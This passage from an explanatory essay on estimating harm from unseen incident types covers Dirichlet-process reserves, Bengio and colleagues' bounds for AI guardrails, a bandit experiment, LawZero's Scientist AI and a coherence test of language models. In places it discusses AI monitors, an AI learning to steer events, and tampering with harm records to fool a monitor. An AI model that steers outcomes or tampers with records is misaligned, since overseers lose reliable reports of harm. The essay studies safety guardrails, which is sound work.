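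Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's diagonal argument in one way, because it is not computable and the sequence that would defeat it need not be computable either. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, concludes that the proposal avoids the argument in this kind of way only "to fatally fall prey" to it in another. Kusum shows where computability fails. A program can approximate the probability of a whole file from below, but a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities. A program can therefore only produce guesses that converge to the right forecast, without showing how far off each guess is.

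Allowing more powerful computation does not help. Kusum imagines giving the computer an oracle, a device that answers some questions no program can answer. The old forecasts may then become computable, but the class of hypotheses also grows, and its best predictor cannot be computed even with the oracle. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the approach as an attempt to meet two plausible computability requirements, and says that a generalised version of Putnam's argument defeats this attempt. He also questions whether the approach justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses.

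A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. It can avoid the contradiction by randomising where either definite answer would be refuted. The class of hypotheses can then contain its own best predictor. Similarly, if a guard chooses between two wards by tossing a coin, a thief who knows the method but not the result will find a given ward unguarded only half the time. No ordinary computer can fully reproduce the oracle, so it shows that a consistent ideal exists but does not give the monitor a usable prior.

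### Systems that propose theories

Recent systems use neural networks to search for theories that a person would otherwise have to write down. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents NEO, which learns from pairs of observations made before and after a change. It explains each pair as a short program built from basic operations such as "rotate", "move left" and "paint". NEO learns a shared set of operations across many pairs without being given the operations or the programs, and a penalty on length makes it prefer short programs.

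Baek and colleagues test whether a program is a theory or only a description of one example by inferring it from that example and running it on a different starting point that underwent the same change. They report that NEO's programs transfer in this way, and that NEO can combine operations into programs longer than any underlying its training data.

NEO's formal model assigns probabilities to programs it has never built, as long as they use only operations in its vocabulary. Because the true number of operations is unknown, the vocabulary's size is fixed before training, and operations outside it get no probability. The practical version also omits the part of the calculation that would compare its choices with a prior. It would be sensible to use a Dirichlet process to supply an unlimited vocabulary, though each new operation would still be a transformation that NEO's shared network can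 carry out.

In a different design, *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) uses a group of language-model agents to propose physical laws and experiments. A separate program, without a language model, checks what the data can determine by calculating how the predictions respond to each parameter of the current law. If some change in the parameters leaves all the predictions the same, the data cannot determine those parameters. The program can then report that the data are sufficient but the agents have not found the law, that a better experiment of the same kind would help, or that no experiment of this kind can help.

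Shetty and Braga-Neto ran the check on 62 systems of equations from a public benchmark and found that the parameters of 60 were identifiable from the start. One more system needed an extra starting condition. No experiment allowed by the protocol could make the parameters of the last, an electrical circuit, identifiable. In a second benchmark, of invented physical worlds, they found two worlds where top marks for explanation required a distinction that no permitted experiment could make. All 15 models that predicted motion accurately in those worlds failed on explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where the distinction was testable.

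In Shetty and Braga-Neto's own test world, the system reached a set depth of discovery in all eight runs when the experiments could identify the law, compared with one in eight when they could not. They caution that this is not a measure of ability, partly because the instructions in the successful condition also mentioned that a relevant property existed.

LLM-IDEA gives no probability to laws that its agents have not proposed. It comes closest with the verdict that the data are sufficient but the law is still missing, though this is a conclusion about the current law's parameters and is not expressed as a number. Shetty and Braga-Neto also describe a rival, the Model Discovery Agent, which keeps a Bayesian posterior over models and chooses the experiment with the greatest expected value. Their description does not mention reserving any of that posterior for models outside the set.

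A language model could in principle serve as G₀, since it gives some probability to almost any text. A Dirichlet process with this base measure would explicitly reserve probability for new clusters, and a new cluster could be a theory about the drug supplier even if no report mentions suppliers. But the probability that a language model will write a theory depends on its training texts, and there is no reason to expect that probability to match the probability that the theory is true. The file also cannot support the supplier theory until someone records which supplier each ward used.

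## What the reserve adds to a harm estimate

Whatever G₀ ranges over, the monitor still has to turn the reserve into a forecast of harm. Suppose the forecast concerns serious harm, meaning death or permanent injury. Under a Dirichlet-process mixture, the probability that report 101 involves serious harm is

Σ n_k/(α + n) × h_k + α/(α + n) × h₀

The sum runs over the known clusters, where n_k is the number of reports in cluster k and h_k is its estimated rate of serious harm. h₀ is the average rate under G₀. The last product is everything the reserve adds directly. A Pitman-Yor prior changes only the weights. The formula applies the law of total probability, under which an event's probability is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is.

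### A small reserve and a large harm

Suppose serious harm follows 2 per cent of falls, 4 per cent of medication errors, 5 per cent of equipment failures, 10 per cent of wrong-patient cases and 20 per cent of fires. With α = 1, the known types contribute 3.17 percentage points to the forecast. The reserve is 0.99 per cent. It adds about 0.01 points if the mean rate of serious harm for new types under G₀ is 1 per cent, and about 0.5 points if that rate is 50 per cent. In the second case, about a seventh of the forecast comes from unseen types.

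The table shows the reserve's contribution, in percentage points, for three priors and three values of h₀.

| Prior | Reserve | h₀ = 1% | h₀ = 10% | h₀ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 0.99% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Dirichlet, α = 3 | 2.91% | 0.03 | 0.29 | 1.46 |
| Pitman-Yor, α = 1, d = 0.5 | 3.47% | 0.03 | 0.35 | 1.73 |

Changing the prior multiplies the reserve's contribution to the harm estimate by at most 3.5, while changing h₀ multiplies it by 50. The file gives some evidence about the size of the reserve, which is 0.9 per cent at the best-fitting α. But it contains no reports from unseen types, so the only evidence about h₀ is the harm that known types have caused, which helps only if future types resemble them.

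A rare kind of disaster can be missing from even a very long file of reports. Suppose one type in twenty always causes serious harm and the other nineteen do so in 1 per cent of cases. The average probability of serious harm for a new type is then 5.95 per cent, and the disastrous types account for 84 per cent of it. A file with five types has a 77 per cent chance of including no disastrous one. Under the Dirichlet process with α = 1, a million reports contain only about 14 types, which still leaves a 49 per cent chance of including none. A monitor whose file included none would probably put h₀, the estimated harm rate for a new type, near 1 per cent.

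G₀ also affects the forecast through the known types, because it is the prior for their harm rates. Suppose the monitor does not know these rates and the file contains two serious cases, one fall and one medication error. If G₀ is uniform between 0 and 100 per cent, the forecast for report 101 is 5.9 per cent. If G₀ averages 1 per cent and carries the same weight, equal to two observed reports, the forecast is 2.0 per cent. The reserve accounts for only 0.5 percentage points of the difference. The rest arises because the uniform G₀ pulls the estimate for every known type towards 50 per cent, especially for types with few reports. For example, the estimated harm rate for fires is 33 per cent, although the only reported fire harmed nobody seriously.

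### Harm without an upper limit

The reserve can add no more than its own size to a probability of harm, because that probability cannot exceed 100 per cent under any explanation. Its contribution to an expected amount of harm has no such limit. In the earlier example of 50 falls, harm is measured in days on the doubling scale, the typical fall causes two days of harm, and the reserve is 2.0 per cent. The falls contribute 2.5 days to the expected harm of the next report. The table gives the reserve's contribution for four widths of G₀, all of which leave the reserve at 2.0 per cent.

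| Standard deviation of G₀ | Average harm of a new type | Added to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 days | 0.06 days |
| 2.8 | 17 days | 0.3 days |
| 3.9 | 98 days | 1.9 days |
| 10 | 69 billion days | 1.4 billion days |

The last width looked sensible earlier for deciding whether a sixteen-day report belonged to a new type, but it is useless for forecasting the average harm. A bell curve on the doubling scale gives a little probability to enormous numbers of days, and these dominate the average. Even if the monitor caps harm at 100 years, the reserve adds about 75 days, thirty times as much as the falls.

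Learning G₀ from the known types can make this worse. The Student's t forecast for a sixth type, which the monitor derived from the five known ones, has such heavy tails on the doubling scale that the average number of days is infinite, so any positive reserve makes the expected harm infinite too. The probability of exceeding a given level is still usable, because a few extremely large values cannot dominate it. The chance that a new type has a typical harm of 1,000 days or more was 0.5 per cent, so with a reserve of 0.99 per cent, the chance that report 101 opens such a cluster is about 1 in 20,000. This figure still depends on G₀.

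### From averages to bounds

The monitor's formula averages over possibilities, which can dilute a correct warning. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study how to bound the true probability of harm instead. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If only that member foresees harm, a vote will hide the warning, but the most pessimistic member's estimate can never be lower than the right member's. The paper's bounds refine the rule of using the most pessimistic estimate by accounting for how probable each theory is.

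In this framework, a theory is a probability distribution over observations that also gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. The results require a countable set of theories, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end. The set must include the true theory, with a prior probability above zero.

The simpler bound, Proposition 3.3, also assumes that observations are independent draws from the same distribution and that no two theories on the list predict exactly the same data. The posterior probability of the true theory then tends to one, so after some number of observations it exceeds that of every other theory. The monitor picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the monitor can pick a different theory only if that theory's probability of harm is at least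 as high as the true one's, so the chosen theory never understates the risk.

Suppose theory A has a posterior of 90 per cent and gives an action a 1 per cent chance of harm, while theory B has a posterior of 10 per cent and gives it a 50 per cent chance. Multiplying each posterior by its harm estimate gives 0.9 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B, so the bound uses B's estimate of 50 per cent, while the weighted average is 5.9 per cent. If B's posterior falls to 1 per cent, A has the larger product and the bound drops to 1 per cent. That is a serious error if B is true and the early data were misleading. Proposition 3.3 guarantees that such errors eventually stop, but gives no limit on how many observations this takes.

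### When actions shape the data

An agent that chooses its own actions does not receive independent draws from one distribution. For example, a hospital that never gives a certain drug will not learn what the drug does, and the true theory about it may never become more probable than its rivals. The second result does not assume independence and relies on a weaker property of the posterior.

Bengio and colleagues show that one divided by the posterior probability of the true theory does not increase on average as evidence accumulates. The chance that it ever rises twentyfold is therefore at most one in twenty. If a share price behaved this way and the chance were higher, an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it after a twentyfold rise. For any δ, the posterior of the true theory stays above δ times its prior forever with probability at least 1 − δ. If the prior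 is 1 per cent, for example, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the posterior never falls below 0.05 per cent.

Proposition 4.5 turns this into a bound on harm. The monitor ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fixed fraction, the cut-off, of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If the cut-off is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always kept, so the highest probability of harm under any kept theory is an upper bound on the true probability at every time and for every action.

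The sedative example, in which two explanations predict the same reports, shows how this bound differs from an average. If the explanations have equal posteriors, the averaged forecast of harm after the hospital stops using X stays at 35 per cent however many reports arrive. Proposition 4.5, which allows several theories to make the same predictions, would give a bound of 50 per cent, which is correct if confusion is the common cause.

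The bound can be overcautious. Consider a theory that agrees with all current knowledge but adds that every fall on 1 January next year will be fatal. No report filed before that date can be evidence against that addition. If the theory's posterior is 0.1 per cent and the cut-off is 0.05 per cent, the bound for a fall on that day is 100 per cent, while the average rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, because even an arbitrarily large dataset may not rule out simple theories that wrongly predict harm.

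An unlucky observation can also lower the posterior of the true theory permanently. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 10 per cent and gives the first observation a probability of 5 per cent, while its only rival gives it a probability of 100 per cent. The posterior of the true theory then drops to 0.55 per cent, and it stays there if the two theories agree about everything afterwards. Bengio and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that nobody can substantially improve the guarantee in general.

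Another difficulty is that one theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. The two make identical predictions while the recording works. If staff stop filing reports of serious falls, the theory about records will fit the file better, much as the food inspector's mixture misclassified contaminated strips as infected food. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering with the records as a harm in itself. With a small enough cut-off, the theory about real harm would then very probably still be on the list at the first attempt to tamper.

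### Why a Dirichlet process does not meet the conditions

The bounds require the true distribution to have positive prior probability. A Dirichlet process with a continuous G₀ covers uncountably many distributions and gives each one prior probability zero, so the cut-off in Proposition 4.5 would have to be below zero.

The proof of Proposition 3.3 fails for a related reason. It rests on Doob's theorem, which holds except on a set of theories with prior probability zero. A theory with a positive prior on a countable list cannot be in that set, but any theory might be when they all have prior probability zero. Bengio and colleagues call the uncountable case "a delicate problem" and point to consistency results such as Schwartz's. That kind of consistency helps a monitor with independent reports, but only in the long run, whereas Proposition 4.5 gives protection at every stage.

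The monitor could make the list countable by rounding the shares. If harm falls into four ranges and each range's share is a whole percentage, there are 176,851 possible distributions. With equal priors, a 95 per cent guarantee would require a cut-off below about 1 in 3.5 million. The guarantee would also require the true shares to be whole percentages, which they almost certainly are not.

When the true theory is missing from the list, independent observations move the posterior towards the listed theories closest to it, as they would in the hospital that omitted chemical spills. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior may never settle if two theories are equally close. In their example, a coin is fair, but the prior allows only two equal and opposite biases. If the biases are 60 and 40 per cent heads, an excess of ten heads makes the first about 58 times as probable as the second,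 and an excess of ten tails does the reverse. The posterior keeps swinging forever between near certainty in one bias and near certainty in the other. If the two theories disagreed about harm, the harm forecast would swing too.

A whole Dirichlet-process mixture can also enter the list as a single theory. In Proposition 4.5, a theory is a distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and the mixture is one such distribution once its kernel, α and G₀ are fixed. The monitor could give it a prior of 10 per cent beside other theories. If the reports follow the restaurant rule and each new type's harm is drawn from G₀, the proposition's conditions hold. The bound then covers the mixture's forecast, including the reserve's contribution. That forecast is an average over all the types G₀ allows, so the next type to appear could be far more harmful than forecast without contradicting the guarantee.

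### An experiment with exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, or arms, each described by ten features that are either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has, and the actual reward varies around that average with a variance of 1. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists, updates them after each reward and tends to choose arms it expects to give high rewards. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the game explodes and the episode ends, so high reward and harm go together, as they do when profit conflicts with safety.

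Before each step, a guardrail rejects any arm whose estimated chance of explosion is above a set level. Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. Two use the researchers' propositions, one uses the posterior average, as the monitor's formula does, and one is given the hidden list.

- The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions when the permitted risk was low. At a permitted risk of 10 per cent it had many, which is unsurprising, because 25 steps at that risk would end in an explosion 93 per cent of the time.
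- The posterior average led to no explosions at low permitted risks and frequent ones at higher risks, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
- The guardrail from Proposition 4.5 depended strongly on the cut-off. Near 0 it rejected almost every arm, so explosions and rewards were both low. Near 1 it rejected few arms and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
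- The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 was about as cautious as that of Proposition 4.5 with a low cut-off, although the game violates its assumptions.

Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so Proposition 4.5 gives no guarantee unless the cut-off is below this, and a 95 per cent guarantee needs a cut-off below about 1 in 20,000. At larger cut-offs, in a separate run with random choices and no rejections, the bound exceeded the true risk far more often than the theory guaranteed. This is only limited reassurance, because most of the overestimates were for safer arms. For arms with a true explosion risk of 50 per cent, a large cut-off usually gave an estimate that was too low.

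The simulation always draws the true list from the same 1,024 lists that the agent considers, so the experiment measures caution among known theories, not the response to a new kind of harm. If the game also exploded whenever the agent chose the same arm three times in a row, no candidate would contain that rule. The three guardrails that rely on the posterior would give the rule no probability, and there is no reserve for explanations outside the candidates.

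### The Scientist AI predictor

A later proposal is meant to ensure that the true theory is on the list by making the list as broad as language allows. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead, is developing a system called Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe its central part, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code is true. The design separates observations, such as "the nurse wrote that the pump failed", from latent statements, such as "the pump failed", whose truth the network has to infer. Training pushes the network towards the Bayesian posterior given a fixed set of data, and never rewards it for the consequences of its answers, to reduce the danger that it will learn to steer events.

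The network can answer directly or by averaging over latent statements proposed by a second component, the Explainer. For report 101, these might be "the ward was short of nurses" or "the pump was more than ten years old". The average has the same form as the monitor's formula, with latent statements in place of clusters. The formal model has no separate reserve. Its prior covers causal models, and Bengio and colleagues give an example that favours models with short descriptions, much like Solomonoff's prior. They require every causal model to have a positive prior and at least one to be correct, and they defend the second requirement by noting that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific theory.

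In theory, this goes further than any reserve for new clusters, because the staffing theory and the supplier theory both have positive probability before anyone thinks of them. But a forecast uses only a small sample of latent statements. If 1 per cent of the explanations that the Explainer proposes mention the supplier, there is an 82 per cent chance that a forecast averaging over 20 of them includes none that do. The forecast would then reflect the supplier only if the network's direct judgement accounted for it.

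The language could even contain the sentence "this incident has a cause that nobody has described". Its probability would correspond to the reserve, and the probability of serious harm given that sentence to h₀. The network would have to produce both numbers, and the records would provide as little evidence about the second as the hospital's file does about h₀.

The paper also requires every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, on the grounds that the laws of nature do not change. A first chemical spill can meet this requirement, since the chemistry was the same before the spill. But the network must still infer, from records without spills, which old mechanism will matter and how much harm it will do.

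### Safety relative to a posterior

The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues covers networks that do not match the posterior exactly and may therefore be dangerous. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the network's own estimate, would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. A network counts as dangerous if using it with this guardrail would still raise the odds of that harm beyond a limit the designers set. The theorem groups networks by how far they are from the posterior overall. The chance that training produces a dangerous network is at most the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, times the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

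The argument that the share is tiny assumes that the harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance, the probability of this harm would be 10 to the power −20,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that the figures are illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also acknowledge that neither of the two numbers in the bound can be computed directly.

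The definition of danger uses odds from the posterior, not from the true distribution. Suppose that releasing an answer would raise the true probability of a disaster from 1 to 30 per cent, but the data contain so little about the mechanism that the posterior probability rises only from 1 to 1.1 per cent. The true odds of disaster then rise 42-fold, but the posterior odds rise by a factor of only 1.1, so a network that reproduces the posterior perfectly could pass as safe.

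Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards, and they leave harms from honest mistakes due to lack of data outside the scope of their argument. They separately assume that the posterior itself would be safe to use behind the guardrail. They also compare the network's possible overconfidence to that of an established scientific theory under conditions that nobody has tested. LawZero's announcement of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), similarly says that the case does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. The theorem addresses deception, so it does not cover mistakes that a monitor makes out of ignorance, such as when it has never seen a chemical spill.

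### Whether the parts agree with the whole

A system that forecasts harm by adding up cases also needs its probabilities to agree with one another. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether current language models, which have not had Scientist AI's training, satisfy the law of total probability. Each item gave a model records, such as an inspection log that pointed to one of three faults. The model answered separate questions about the probability of an event, of each hidden state, and of the event given each state. Every item had a known correct answer. Seven models each answered the same 1,590 prompts.

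Potash measured disagreement in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the sums of their parts by 0.08 and 0.12 on average, which is less than two percentage points. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the difference was 0.27 to 0.35 and persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger disagreements went with less accurate answers.

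A gap of 0.35 would be the difference between a harm forecast of 3.2 per cent and one of 4.5 per cent. That is more than twice what the hospital's reserve adds when α is 1 and unseen types cause serious harm half the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because Potash kept the correct answers between 10 and 90 per cent and gave a complete list of hidden states with every item. The log always pointed to one of the three faults, so the models never had to estimate how likely a fourth was or how much harm it might do.
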